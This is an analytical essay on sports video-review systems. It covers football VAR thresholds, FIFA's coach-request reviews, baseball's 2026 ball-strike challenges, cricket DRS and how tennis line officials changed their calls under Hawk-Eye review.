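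| No second yellow card for the same challenge by Maatsen | 5 of 5 | Had no power to review it | No vote |

The VAR corrected both of the factual errors but none of the errors of judgement. One round is a small sample, though, and VARs sometimes correct judgements. In the opening round, a VAR intervened to have Gomes sent off for kicking out at an opponent after the ball had gone, and the panel supported this 5–0, according to the Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Panel Matchweek 1* (2026).

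The Alisson penalty shows why a high threshold can be reasonable. Three panellists thought the referee was wrong and two thought he was right. If VARs were divided in the same way and intervened whenever they disagreed with the referee, about three in five would cancel the penalty. The result would depend on who was the VAR that day, and the match would have stopped for several minutes to replace one contestable opinion with another. If all five would reach the same decision, the result wouldn't depend on which of them was the VAR. A high threshold therefore treats disagreement between experts somewhat as cricket treats error in ball tracking.

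The VAR's decision not to intervene over the Bogle challenge is harder to defend. Four of the five panellists thought the challenge was a penalty, but the panel backed the VAR by only 3–2. So two trained panellists who had watched and discussed the clips thought the error was clear and obvious. That standard keeps the VAR out of close judgements about fouls, but deciding whether an error is clear can also be a close judgement.

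The panel is a useful check on officials, though it isn't fully independent of them. The league and Pro Ref each have a vote, and they agree the list of incidents and train the panellists. The panel's five members also vote after a discussion. If the members voted before hearing one another, the split would be better evidence of how widely officials would differ.

### Facts that depend on a judgement

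Even a small factual error can be corrected. If tracking puts an attacker three centimetres offside, the VAR may have the goal disallowed, but a penalty given on the referee's judgement may stand even when four out of five experts consider it wrong. The evidence needed to change a decision therefore depends on whether the question is classified as one of fact or judgement.

The line between fact and judgement is less clear in practice than in the rules. In the Liverpool match, the panel called Frimpong's offside "factual", but the pass had touched a defender before reaching him. A defender who deliberately plays the ball can make an attacker's earlier offside position irrelevant, so someone had to decide whether this touch was a "controlled action", which no camera could have measured. The panel decided it was not. For Maatsen's foul on Saka, the location of the contact was a fact, but calling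 it a foul was still a judgement.

Offside also has a small margin. When Newcastle scored at Tottenham in the same round, the attacker's position was so close that it fell within the "thicker lines", and the panel said this led to an onside result. This margin seems to favour the attacker whatever the assistant originally decided, so the same position should always get the same result. Under umpire's call in cricket, the result can depend on the original decision.

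The VAR could reduce the confusion by splitting such decisions into their parts. In Frimpong's case, he would report the position as a measurement and the defender's touch as an opinion. The referee could accept the measurement without going to the screen but would have to review the touch there. This would also have helped in the 2026 Manchester derby, where the VAR treated interference as if the measurements had settled it. It would lengthen some offside checks, and football's administrators already disagree about how much checking there should be.

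### How often should the VAR step in?

UEFA, European football's governing body, wants video assistant referees (VARs) to concentrate on clear mistakes. Its head of refereeing, Roberto Rosetti, said that some reviews were "not connected with football" and warned against "microscopic situations". Lawson (2026), in *Roberto Rosetti says some VAR reviews were 'not connected with football'*, reported that UEFA had launched a project called Clear Line to show fans when the VAR should intervene. UEFA also wants the five biggest European leagues to apply similar standards.

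In the 2025–26 season, the Premier League had the lowest rate of VAR interventions in Europe. It also had one handball penalty every 17.27 matches, compared with one every 10.93 in Germany, 10.56 in Spain, 10.00 in Italy and 9.27 in France. That is 22 penalties in the Premier League's 380 matches. At the combined rate of the other four leagues, it would have had about 37, a difference probably too large to be due to chance.

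This does not show that England's threshold for intervention caused the gap. Referees award some handball penalties without the VAR's help, and English officials may simply interpret the handball law more leniently. To separate the two explanations, the leagues could ask their VARs to judge the same clips twice, first deciding whether there was an offence and then whether they would intervene.

FIFA has pushed in the other direction by giving VARs more kinds of decision to check. Its 2026 rule package, which covers much more than the VAR, adds checks on second yellow cards, mistaken identity and corners. Pierluigi Collina, FIFA's chief refereeing officer, described the package as "landmark changes", according to Insider Sport (2026). SPORTbible reported that FIFA was particularly keen on the corner checks, while UEFA and the Premier League opposed them. Each competition can therefore choose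 whether to use the corner checks.

FIFA argues that an obvious mistake should not stand when an official with a screen can correct it at once. A wrongly awarded corner can lead directly to a goal, and nobody can reverse the award after the restart. Corner reviews must also be immediate, which limits the delay. The objection is that corners are much more common than penalties, so even quick checks add up. The IFAB's *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* now has to exempt corners from the requirement that all its general principles apply in every match, which suggests that corners fit awkwardly with a system designed for match-changing decisions.

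Rosetti and FIFA are partly arguing about different things. Rosetti's complaint is about how small an error should be before the VAR ignores it, while FIFA's change is about which kinds of decision the VAR may review. A competition could therefore let the VAR check corners and still have it ignore microscopic contact in the penalty area.

Premier League figures offer some support for more intervention. The panel counted 25 VAR errors in 2025–26, up from 18 the season before, and only three were wrong interventions, according to Adom Online. The other 22 were presumably cases where the VAR should have intervened and did not. However, the league has the most restrained VARs in Europe, so we would expect most of their errors to be omissions. The count also leaves out the minutes that players and spectators spend waiting and the goals they hesitate to celebrate, which are much of what worries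 Rosetti.

### Does the referee really decide?

Formally, the referee can reject the VAR's advice and uphold the original call. *A Guide To Video Assistance Referee*, from the Asian Football Confederation, tells referees to treat information from a VAR as they would information from an assistant referee.

A referee who goes to the monitor already knows that a colleague with more camera angles thinks the decision was clearly wrong, and so do thousands of spectators. At Chelsea on 30 August 2025, Fulham's Josh King scored in the 22nd minute, and the VAR reviewed at length a possible foul by Rodrigo Muniz in the build-up. The referee, Rob Jones, went to the monitor and disallowed the goal. The BBC reported that the review panel later found the VAR's intervention mistaken, and Howard Webb called the decision a "misjudgement".

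Jones had the power to stop that error but did not use it. His final ruling does not show whether he watched the replay and honestly agreed or gave the VAR's opinion too much weight. A referee hears only what the video team says to him directly, so Jones may also have been unaware of any doubts they discussed before sending him to the screen.

Referees rarely reject the VAR's advice. This could mean that the second look is a formality, as people often argue, or that the system is well run and VARs mostly step in when the original decision was clearly wrong. Suppose VARs send referees to the screen 100 times, and the original decision was clearly wrong in 95 of those cases. Referees who judge every case perfectly will accept the advice 95 times, and referees who accept everything will do so 100 times. A critic could therefore take an acceptance rate of 97% as a sign of deference, while a refereeing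 body could take it as a sign that VARs select cases well.

The useful figure is how often referees reject wrong advice. Only five of the 100 reviews in this example involve wrong advice, so the other 95 don't help measure it. A referee who rejects the advice in four of those five is a valuable safeguard, but one who rejects it in none only adds delay, since the result would be the same if the VAR decided alone.

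The Premier League's weekly results do not show how often referees reject the VAR's advice. They mark each check "Y" or "N" for whether it led to an overturn, so a referee who went to the screen and kept his decision would get an "N", the same as one whom the VAR never contacted. Two of the three wrong interventions in 2025–26 led to a disallowed goal and a penalty, so the referee did not stop the mistake in those cases. But when a referee rejects bad advice, there is no wrong result, and the count of errors may leave the case out. A separate column for rejected advice, with the panel's vote on each case, would do much to show how often referees catch the VAR's mistakes.

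An experiment could answer it sooner. Pro Ref could show referees the same clips of their colleagues' decisions and tell half the referees that the VAR had recommended a change. Clips like the Konsa penalty, where the panel thought the VAR should stay out, would be the most revealing. If referees who heard about a recommendation were much more likely to change the decision, they would be responding to the recommendation as well as the pictures. Some of that would be sensible, because a good VAR's opinion is evidence, but it would be worrying if the shift were so large that referees also accepted recommendations with plainly weak support.

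Cricket's on-field umpires have even less discretion in an lbw review, because the tracking categories determine the result. When Aleem Dar reversed his lbw decision in Lahore because of a false ball path, he was following the rule. The picture surprised him, but the procedure gave him no way to act on his surprise.

This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. A biased reviewer has a real choice and doesn't use it. The VAR at Villa Park could have seen the goal on a replay but didn't look because nothing had signalled a goal, so his case fits automation bias better than Dar's does. Edge detection leaves cricket's third umpires with a similar choice, and they sometimes use it. Sharfuddoula gave Yashasvi Jaiswal out in Melbourne because he saw a deflection, although Snicko showed no spike.

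A few well-known incidents cannot show how common the bias is, because reviewers who catch a bad reading don't make the news. Cricket's umpire trainers could measure it by mixing a few false ball paths in with real ones and counting how many the third umpires query. They would also need to count queries about correct paths, because an umpire who questions everything would catch every false path but be of little use in a match.

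### What slow motion does to a judgement

A referee who reviews a foul independently may still get a distorted impression from the replay. At quarter speed, a tackle that took a fifth of a second lasts almost a second, so the player can seem to have had time to pull out of it.

In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Jochim Spitz and colleagues (2018) asked 88 elite football referees to judge filmed fouls at normal speed or in slow motion, and compared their answers with reference decisions by experts. The referees were about as accurate in deciding whether there had been a foul at normal speed (61%) as in slow motion (63%), but they chose more severe punishments in slow motion.

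The similar accuracy suggests that slow motion did not simply help referees see how bad the tackles were. If it had, we might expect it to improve their decisions about the foul itself too. The experiment was simpler than a real review because no VAR recommended a change and no crowd was waiting. Those pressures might add to the effect of the replay or hide it, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size in a match.

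The effect also interferes with the threshold, because a yellow card that looked reasonable at normal speed may look clearly wrong after four slow replays. The referee may watch the same replays as the VAR and repeat the VAR's mistake instead of correcting it.

Football's protocol reserves slow motion mainly for facts, such as the point of contact, and calls for normal speed when officials judge the intensity of a foul. That division is sensible, but the order of the replays matters too. A referee who first sees the point of contact in slow motion may keep that impression even after watching the incident at normal speed. The VAR could instead show the incident at normal speed first and ask the referee for a provisional view of its severity, before slowing the picture down to check where the contact was.

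## Who should be able to call for a review?

A rule on how strong the evidence must be matters only once a review has started. A player can ask for one, an official can check every major incident, or tracking software can raise an alert automatically. The choice affects which errors get reviewed, how long play stops and who can abuse the system.

### Players, officials and automatic alerts

In tennis's challenge system, a player has two or three challenges a set and keeps any that succeed. Players very rarely run out, according to Almog and colleagues, so uncorrected errors are usually ones the player did not notice or did not think worth contesting. Stopping a rally to challenge is also risky, because a player who is wrong loses the point. Play stops for a review only when a player objects, and that player was often close to the ball. At Wimbledon in 2025, players could not challenge line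 calls.

Players can abuse this right by getting help from people who have seen a replay. In a Test in Bengaluru in March 2017, the umpire gave Australia's captain, Steve Smith, out lbw. Smith looked to his team's dressing room for advice on whether to ask for a review. The rules forbid this, and the umpires intervened. Short time limits on requests make such help harder to get.

A VAR can correct an error that no player noticed, but doing so requires extra officials at every match and a check of every major incident. Most checks are brief, but the long ones annoy spectators. The Newcastle United Supporters Trust's *FSA x ProRef Meeting at Premier League HQ 26th October 2026* (2026) reports a poll in which 152 supporters named the change that would most improve their matchday. About 42 wanted a time limit on reviews, and about 38 wanted to scrap VAR. Supporters chose whether to answer, so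 the poll probably overrepresents those with strong opinions.

Footballers cannot formally request a VAR review, so they put pressure on the referee instead. To limit this, the Laws make it a yellow-card offence to keep drawing a television screen in the air.

An automatic alert is harder to influence. At the 2025 Club World Cup, FIFA's offside system sent the assistant referees an audio signal when a player in a clearly offside position touched the ball. The assistant could then raise the flag at once instead of letting the attack continue. However, software can only flag what it can measure. In the 2026 Manchester derby, Fernández affected play without touching the ball, so an alert triggered by a touch would have missed his offence.

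### Football's reviews for coaches

FIFA has developed a cheaper system, Football Video Support, for competitions that cannot afford VAR. No video officials watch the match, so head coaches request reviews. FIFA's *Football Video Support moving forwards and gaining global momentum* (2025) explains that a coach must do this immediately after the incident, by twirling a finger in the air and handing a card to the fourth official. The threshold is the same as for VAR, and the request must concern a decision such as a goal, a penalty or a direct red card. The referee then watches the replay and decides.

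Each team can request two reviews a match and keeps a request if the decision changes, according to FIFA's *What is Football Video Support*. The fourth official also checks the footage after every goal and tells the referee about any clear offence by the attacking team, so a coach doesn't need to use a request on a goal that should not have counted. But if the referee misses a penalty, there is a review only if the coach asks, and the coach may be 60 metres away with a poor view. Players can ask their coach to request a review, which helps if they can tell the coach in time.

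FIFA's Pierluigi Collina opposes letting referees start these reviews themselves because players "would likely try to convince the referee to use it". World Soccer Talk's *FIFA's potential rule change*, which quotes him, also suggests that coaches may make tactical requests late in a match. An unused request is worthless after the final whistle, so a coach whose team is defending a lead in the last minute has little to lose by requesting a review that won't succeed. The stoppage lets tired defenders rest and breaks the momentum of the opponents' attack, which the referee cannot restore by adding time.

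The third tier of Italian men's football and two Spanish leagues adopted the system full-time in August 2025. Tutto C's *L'Inghilterra abbraccia l'FVS* reports that England will follow in January 2027, from the last 16 of the EFL Trophy, a cup for lower-division clubs and some under-21 teams. Coaches there will also have two challenges, according to iefimerida.gr's *Αλλάζει το VAR στην Αγγλία* (2026). STV News reported that Mark Bullingham, chief executive of the English Football Association, has hinted that football more widely could move towards challenges. If the Premier League did this, some errors that the VAR can now correct would stand because a coach missed them or had no challenges left.

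### Baseball's first season of challenges

Baseball has the largest data set on how people use challenges. A pitcher throws the ball past a batter to a catcher, and if the batter does not swing, the umpire behind the catcher calls the pitch a "strike" or a "ball". A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through the strike zone, a rectangle above home plate whose height depends on how tall the batter is. The batter is out after three strikes and walks to first base after four balls.

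In 2026, Major League Baseball (MLB) began letting players challenge ball and strike calls. The batter, pitcher or catcher must ask immediately, and a camera system then upholds or overturns the call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team that has none left at the start of an extra inning gets one more.

MLB could have let the cameras call every pitch, but few players or coaches wanted this. In its 2024 survey, 54% of them preferred challenges, 38% preferred human umpires alone and 8% preferred full automation, according to *Inside Baseball* (2026). Among fans, 23% preferred full automation, though challenges were their most popular choice too.

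*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers the 1,974 games from opening day to 24 August 2026. Players made 8,447 challenges, or 4.28 a game, and 53.6% succeeded. If each took 15 seconds, challenges would have added about a minute to a game.

The researchers also used pitch tracking to find the wrong calls that players could have challenged but didn't. When a call was wrong by one to three inches (2.5 to 7.6 cm), the batting side challenged about 19% to 30% of the time, and the fielding side about 31% to 65%. Catchers may have a better view of where the ball crosses the plate, but the data cannot show whether this explains the difference. An unchallenged call also does not show whether the player missed the error or decided to save the challenge.

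Lee and colleagues built two models to see what evidence players relied on. Both predicted whether a challenge would succeed, one from the pitch's exact position relative to the zone and the other from only the information available to the player at the time. Across much of the middle range of the first model's predictions, the share of calls that players challenged varied by only about 6 percentage points, compared with about 21 points over the corresponding range of the second. Players therefore responded mainly to cues they could observe, and these cues were an imperfect guide to which calls were wrong. Even when the observable evidence strongly favoured a challenge, players often let the call stand.

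### When is a challenge worth making?

A player has to weigh the chance of correcting this call against the possible need for the challenge later. Let *q* be the chance of success, *G* the gain from a corrected call and *L* the value of the challenge that the team loses if it fails. The team should challenge when

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *L*.

This is the same as requiring *q* to be greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*). A player needs less confidence to challenge when more is at stake, but more confidence when losing the challenge would do greater harm.

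*Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a call against Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals. There were two outs in the first inning, with runners on first and second, and the next ball or strike would end Marte's turn. The umpire called a strike, which put Marte out and ended the inning. Pitch tracking placed the ball outside the strike zone, but Marte did not challenge.

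A successful challenge would have loaded the bases and been worth an average of 0.782 runs. A failed one would have used up one of the team's two challenges, an estimated loss of 0.090 runs later in the game. Marte therefore needed only a 10.3% chance of success to justify challenging (0.090 / (0.782 + 0.090)).

In the researchers' model, a challenge had about a 39% chance of success if the player's impression matched the pitch's tracked location. The expected gain is 0.39 × 0.782, or 0.305 runs, and the expected loss is 0.61 × 0.090, or 0.055 runs. A challenge would have gained about a quarter of a run on average, even though it would have failed more often than not.

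Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds did the opposite, successfully challenging the first pitch of his turn at bat, also with two outs in the first inning but with nobody on base. The correction was worth only 0.032 runs, and a failed challenge would have lost 0.085, so he needed to be at least 72.6% sure. The challenge may have been a good risk if he was very confident, but his success doesn't show that it was.

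Pipping-Gamón and colleagues then used 983 games from the second half of the season to test a policy based on this rule. Correcting every wrong call would have been worth 1.347 runs a game across both teams. The players recovered 0.452 of these runs, and the policy would have recovered 0.536. It made more challenges than the players (6.14 a game instead of 4.59) but succeeded less often (43.8% instead of 54.7%). A team that judged its players by their success rate would discourage some of the challenges that the policy recommends.

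The improvement is small, about one run every 12 games, and depends on a model of what players can see. The researchers cannot tell how much of the players' inconsistency came from misjudging the pitch and how much from choosing badly. They also kept the recorded pitches fixed, although a corrected call could have changed what happened next.

Tennis players seem to have done better. Lee and colleagues report that Ran Abramitzky and colleagues, who studied the same trade-off in 2012, found players' behaviour close to the optimal strategy in their model. Tennis players had used challenges for several years by then, while 2026 was the first season of challenges in the major leagues. The decision may also be easier in tennis. If players rarely run out of challenges, losing one matters little, and a player can do well just by challenging whenever there is reasonable doubt about an important point.

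Baseball players do not seem to save their last challenge as much as they should. For a correction worth 0.10 runs at the start of a game, a home batter following the policy would need at least a 47% chance of success to challenge when his team has two challenges left, and 61% when it has one. Lee and colleagues found that players challenged at similar rates whether they had one or two left, except when success looked likely.

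### The review that Australia no longer had

A limit on challenges can leave an error uncorrected even when it decides the match. On 25 August 2019, England needed two runs to beat Australia in the Headingley Test, and Australia needed one wicket. Nathan Lyon's delivery hit Ben Stokes on the pad, Australia appealed for leg before wicket, and umpire Joel Wilson ruled not out. Ball tracking, which Stokes later disputed, showed the ball hitting the stumps. Under the rules, a review would have overturned the decision and given Australia the match, but Australia had no reviews left.

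Australia had no review left because their captain, Tim Paine, had used the last one in the previous over, on an lbw appeal against Stokes's partner, Jack Leach. The ball had bounced outside leg stump, so Leach could not be out. England won in the next over, with Stokes on 135 not out.

Under the decision rule, Paine's review was less careless than it looks in hindsight. Suppose Australia had a 50% chance of winning if play continued, and a successful review would have won the match immediately, a gain of 50 percentage points. Suppose also a 5% chance of a later wrong decision that would lower Australia's chance of winning by the same 50 points if they had no review left. Losing the review would then reduce their chance by 2.5 points on average, so Paine needed only a 2.5 / 52.5, or roughly 5%, chance of success. He may have had even less than that, since the ball bounced outside leg stump,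 but a long shot was reasonable with so little of the match left.

A larger allowance might have helped. Test teams could make two unsuccessful reviews an innings in 2019, and the ICC raised this to three in 2020. If Australia had used their reviews the same way under the later rule, they would have had one left for the appeal against Stokes. But a team with three reviews may use them more freely, so Australia might have used the third on another doubtful appeal before then.

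The same rule supports some limit on challenges. If challenges are unlimited, losing one has no penalty, so *L* is zero and any chance of success justifies a request. The baseball games in the second half of the season had about 146 called pitches each. If players challenged all of them and each review took 15 seconds, a game would last 36 minutes longer. Players would probably not challenge obvious calls for accuracy, but they might do so to rest or to disrupt an opponent's rhythm.

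Letting teams keep successful challenges makes the limit less harsh, because it then discourages weak requests more than strong ones. A player who is certain of an error can challenge at almost no risk, while one who is guessing may lose the challenge. But after two failed challenges, a team can't contest another call, however serious the error.

Cricket's administrators could reduce this risk by having the third umpire automatically check rejected lbw appeals once the fielding side has no reviews left. The third umpire would intervene only if tracking showed "Hitting", the result that already overturns "not out". This would have corrected the Headingley decision, but bowlers would have to wait for a result after every such appeal. Fielders would also have a reason to appeal more often, because every rejected lbw appeal would be reviewed. The administrators would have to decide whether avoiding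 a rare but decisive error is worth these interruptions.

### What the success rate leaves out

Baseball players challenge only a small share of umpires' calls, and they choose ones they suspect are wrong. The 53.6% success rate therefore depends on the players' judgement as well as the umpires', and it does not mean that umpires get half their calls wrong.

Suppose two umpires each make 150 calls in a game. The first makes 15 errors and the second makes five, so their error rates are 10% and 3.3%. In both games, players challenge three wrong calls and three correct ones, so half the challenges succeed. The challenge results are identical because they leave out the errors that nobody contested.

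Using baseball tracking data, Lee and colleagues found that umpires in 2026 miscalled about 19% to 22% of pitches within three inches of an edge of the strike zone and away from its corners, depending on the type of pitch. About a fifth of all called pitches in their twelve-season data fell into this group. At 146 called pitches a game, that suggests roughly six wrong calls a game near the edges, not counting the corners, but players got only 2.3 calls a game overturned.

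The remaining errors are also less evenly balanced than the original ones. Figures from Pipping-Gamón and colleagues show this when we subtract the runs that players recovered from the total that was available:

| Side hurt by the wrong calls | Cost before challenges, runs a game | Recovered by players | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batting | 0.700 | 0.181 | 0.519 |
| Fielding | 0.648 | 0.271 | 0.377 |

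Challenges reduced the runs that wrong calls took from both the batting and fielding sides, but the gap between the sides grew from about 0.05 runs to 0.14. This favours pitchers over batters, because the fielding side corrected a larger share of the errors against it. It does not favour either team, because both teams bat and field. In any challenge system, people who notice errors more easily, or are more willing to object, will get more of them corrected.

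A random audit avoids this bias because it does not depend on anyone objecting. If a league checked 400 randomly chosen calls and found 20 wrong, it could estimate the error rate at 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 7%. Tennis and baseball can check nearly every call against their tracking records.

Football's review panel sees only an agreed list of key incidents, so it is unlikely to see an error that nobody noticed. The panel could also review a random sample of other moments from each round, including ones where the referee let play continue. Most of these would be easy decisions, and a small sample would contain few serious errors. The league could therefore sample more heavily from the penalty area, then weight the results so that these moments counted only for their real share of the match.

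## Do officials decide differently once a machine can correct them?

Challenges and VAR checks correct some decisions after the fact. They may also affect how officials decide in the first place, because officials know that a machine could publicly overturn the call. Officials might relax and leave the hard calls to the machine, or take more care to avoid embarrassment. They might also become more wary of one kind of mistake and make more of another.

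Officials' mistakes can change in kind without changing their overall accuracy. Suppose tennis officials judge 100 close balls and wrongly call 20 out and 10 in. If they wrongly call 10 out and 20 in on the next 100, their accuracy is still 70%, but more of the mistakes now hurt the player receiving the ball rather than the player who hit it.

### Tennis calls before and after Hawk-Eye review

The most direct evidence comes from Almog and colleagues, whose November 2026 estimates replace those in earlier drafts. They studied 698 men's singles matches at 35 tournaments between 2005 and 2008, counting each year's event separately. In 109 of the matches, Hawk-Eye recorded where every ball bounced but players could not yet challenge calls, while in the other 589 they could.

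Hawk-Eye's records do not include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from where the ball landed and who won the point. If a ball landed out and the player who hit it still won the point, the officials must have called it in. If every shot landed in and the player who hit the last one lost the point, they must have called it out. For successful challenges, the researchers used match records to recover the original call. They checked 144 challenges against video and found that they had matched 136 to the right point.

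Before review was introduced, officials wrongly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, this error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher (95% range: about zero to 16), after adjusting for differences such as ball speed, the score and the round. The rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls up to 20 mm inside the line was 4.1 points lower, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The contrast between the two sides of the line is stronger evidence, because the change just outside the line was 14.5 points higher than the average change in the two nearest 20 mm bands inside it, a gap that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.034).

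Only about 0.7% of bounces were within 20 mm of the line, or roughly five a match. Within 100 mm, officials made mistakes on 13.6% of calls before review was introduced, and the rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with it. The standard error is 0.8 points, so the true change could range from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of about 0.5. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* described an earlier estimate as an 8% reduction in mistakes. The new estimate is about the same size, but it is too uncertain to show that officials improved. It does make a large decline in accuracy unlikely, which is evidence that officials did not relax.

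There are also signs that officials took more care. Error rates fell in eight of the ten 20 mm bands that the researchers examined, and therefore in at least three of the five bands outside the line. If officials had only become readier to call balls in, they would have made more mistakes on balls that landed out, at every distance. Unless these declines are due to chance, officials were judging some balls better than before.

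For balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate with review was 2.3 percentage points lower on shots other than serves, but unchanged on serves. Serves averaged 150 km/h and other shots 83 km/h, so officials may have had more to gain from paying attention to the slower balls. For serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%. Perhaps care helped officials when they could see whether the ball was in or out, but on the fastest and closest balls they mostly changed which way they guessed.

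### Why officials leaned towards "in"

Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were trying to avoid an argument. A mistaken "in" call is easier for officials to put right than a mistaken "out" call. When a review shows that a ball called "in" during a rally was out, the challenger wins the point. When a review reverses an "out" call, the chair umpire has to choose between awarding the point and replaying it, and that choice is disputed.

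With review, officials leaned towards calling balls "in", which a simple wish to avoid being overturned would not explain. Players got 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls within 100 mm of the line corrected, but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls, so officials who just wanted fewer reversals would have had reason to lean towards "out".

However, officials may also have learned from their mistakes. Before review was introduced, they made 8.28 mistaken "out" calls and 5.61 mistaken "in" calls for every 100 balls within 100 mm of the line. With review, the figures were 6.27 and 6.19. Officials who had seen on the stadium screen that they called too many balls out might have corrected for this until both mistakes were about equally common.

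The timing of the change is also consistent with learning. Among balls within 20 mm of the line, the share that officials called "in" had been falling by about 0.6 percentage points a month, and after review began it rose by about the same amount each month. A new incentive could have changed calls immediately, though officials may have needed time to find out how unpleasant the replay disputes were.

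Officials also called close balls differently after a reversal in the same match. They called more of them in after a review had changed an "out" call to "in", and fewer after a review had changed "in" to "out". The response to each reversed "out" call was 8.9 points larger than the response to each reversed "in" call, which fits the idea that officials especially wanted to avoid wrongly calling another ball out.

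But officials might react to any review, including one that proves them right, so the researchers compared reversals with failed challenges to the same kind of call. A reversed "out" call was associated with an extra shift of 11.5 points towards "in", and a reversed "in" call with an extra shift of 6.7 points towards "out". The difference between the two shifts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The evidence that officials react to being overturned is therefore stronger than the evidence that they particularly dread having "out" calls reversed.

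The proposed cause also involves two people, the line umpire who usually makes the call and the chair umpire who has to settle the argument about a replay. The records do not identify individual officials, so the researchers could study only the crew as a whole.

Researchers could test the explanation by looking at shots that the opponent had no chance of reaching. The chair umpire can award those points without much argument, so if officials were avoiding arguments, they should shift less towards calling "in" on those shots than on others. If they had learned that they called too many balls out, the shift should be about the same for all shots.

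### Did Hawk-Eye cause the change?

Different officials or a general trend in officiating could have caused some of the shift, because tournaments did not adopt review at random. Almost all the matches without review were played earlier than those with it. Of the tournaments without review, 71% were Masters 1000 events, the highest category in the study, compared with 46% of those with review.

Almog and colleagues tried to rule this out. Ball speeds and landing positions were similar in the two groups, and adjusting for the type of shot and match raised the estimated increase in mistaken "in" calls only from 8.5 to 8.6 points. A senior tennis official who helped introduce Hawk-Eye told them that training, the pool of umpires and the instructions to line judges had not changed substantially.

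Comparing each event with itself, such as Miami before and after it adopted review, reduced the contrast across the line from 14.5 to 10.2 points. Only 17 tournaments remained in this sample, and the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.152). Leaving out one event at a time gave estimates from 7.7 to 12.5 points. The same-event comparison is fairer because it removes lasting differences between tournaments, so 10 points is a safer estimate than 14.5.

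Clay-court tournaments did not use Hawk-Eye review at the time, but they are an imperfect comparison group. Players on clay could already ask the chair umpire to inspect the ball's mark, and the data do not show which calls these inspections changed.

The evidence from within matches helps here, because a trend over several years cannot explain why calls changed soon after a reversal. This evidence is also imperfect, since players chose which calls to challenge. But the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion. Review probably did make officials more willing to call close balls in, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

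### How much is a review system worth?

A tournament considering a review system could count its officials' mistakes and estimate how many the system would correct. The estimate assumes that officials will keep making the same mistakes once they know about the system. Almog and colleagues used calls within 100 mm of the line to calculate how much difference that assumption makes.

| Per 100 calls | No review | Review, if officials' calls had not changed | Review, with the calls officials actually made |
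|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls made | 5.61 | 5.61 | 6.19 |
| Mistaken "out" calls made | 8.28 | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| Mistakes corrected | 0 | 3.68 | 3.45 |
| Mistaken "in" calls left | 5.61 | 3.71 | 4.10 |
| Mistaken "out" calls left | 8.28 | 6.49 | 4.92 |
| Fewer mistakes left than without review | – | 3.68 | 4.86 |

With the officials' actual calls, the system corrects slightly fewer mistakes because there are fewer to correct, but fewer also remain in total. If all mistakes are equally harmful and corrections have no downside, the benefit is 4.86 avoided mistakes instead of 3.68, so the tournament could justify spending about 32% more on the system.

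The researchers expressed this in dollars using a reported charge of $50,000 to run Hawk-Eye on one court for a week in 2007. They assumed 625 close calls that week, which works out to $80 a call. If officials' calls had not changed, the system would pay for itself only if each mistake cost at least $2,174. With the calls officials actually made, that threshold falls to $1,645.

The result depends on treating the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. The change in officials' calls left 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls per 100, but 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls, so the two effects cancel out if a mistaken "in" call is about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call. If it is worse than that, the tournament would overestimate the system's value by ignoring how officials respond.

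Suppose a mistaken "out" call costs $400 and a mistaken "in" call costs $4,000. If officials' calls had not changed, review would save about $83 a call, just enough to cover the $80 charge. With the calls they actually made, it still saves about $74, but the tournament would lose money.

In tennis, either mistake usually loses a player one point at most, so a ratio of four seems unlikely. The researchers note that the harm from the two kinds of mistake can be much less equal in medical diagnosis or criminal trials.

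Correcting a mistake can also do harm, such as making a player replay a point they had almost won. If corrections did as much harm as the mistakes themselves, they would bring no benefit. The system would then be worth buying only if it led officials to make fewer mistakes and each mistake did about $5,650 of harm.

These calculations are more useful for their method than for their numbers. The 32% figure comes from error rates that were not adjusted for differences between the tournaments. It also holds only if officials made fewer mistakes overall, and the adjusted estimates do not firmly establish that they did.

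### The strike zone that umpires call

Major-league baseball umpires faced a similar change when challenges began in 2026. Lee and colleagues compared that season with the previous eleven, using 4.1 million called pitches. For each edge of the strike zone, they estimated the called boundary, where an umpire is equally likely to call a strike or a ball, and how sharply calls change from balls to strikes around it. A sharper change means umpires are better at telling nearby pitches apart.

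The called boundary and the sharpness of the calls were both already changing before 2026, so the researchers compared the 2026 season with a forecast based on the earlier trend. The boundary moved inward, towards the automated zone, by more than the forecast at three of the four edges, while sharpness stayed close to its earlier trend. Umpires had therefore changed where they drew the line, but had not improved more than the earlier trend predicted at telling which side of it a pitch was on.

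The mix of errors changed too. Umpires called strikes on 41.9% of four-seam fastballs, the standard fast pitch, just outside the zone in 2015–2025, but on only 25.0% in 2026. The share of these fastballs just inside the zone that they wrongly called balls barely changed, from 15.3% to 15.4%. For changeups, a slower pitch, mistaken strikes fell from 40.8% to 20.2%, but mistaken balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. Total errors fell for all six pitch types the researchers studied, so umpires gained more from this shift than tennis officials did from theirs.

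However, baseball also changed its definition of the strike zone in 2026. The traditional rulebook describes a three-dimensional space above home plate, with its height set by the batter's stance. The automated zone is a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. *Inside Baseball* (2026) explains that the automated system had already enforced a zone different from the rulebook's in earlier trials.

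Umpires may therefore have moved their boundary because the league had redefined the zone, not because players could challenge them. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the same rectangle and adjusted for differences in the official zone. But every umpire experienced both changes at once, so no group experienced only one. The error rates for earlier seasons also count as mistakes some calls that may have been correct under the definition used at the time.

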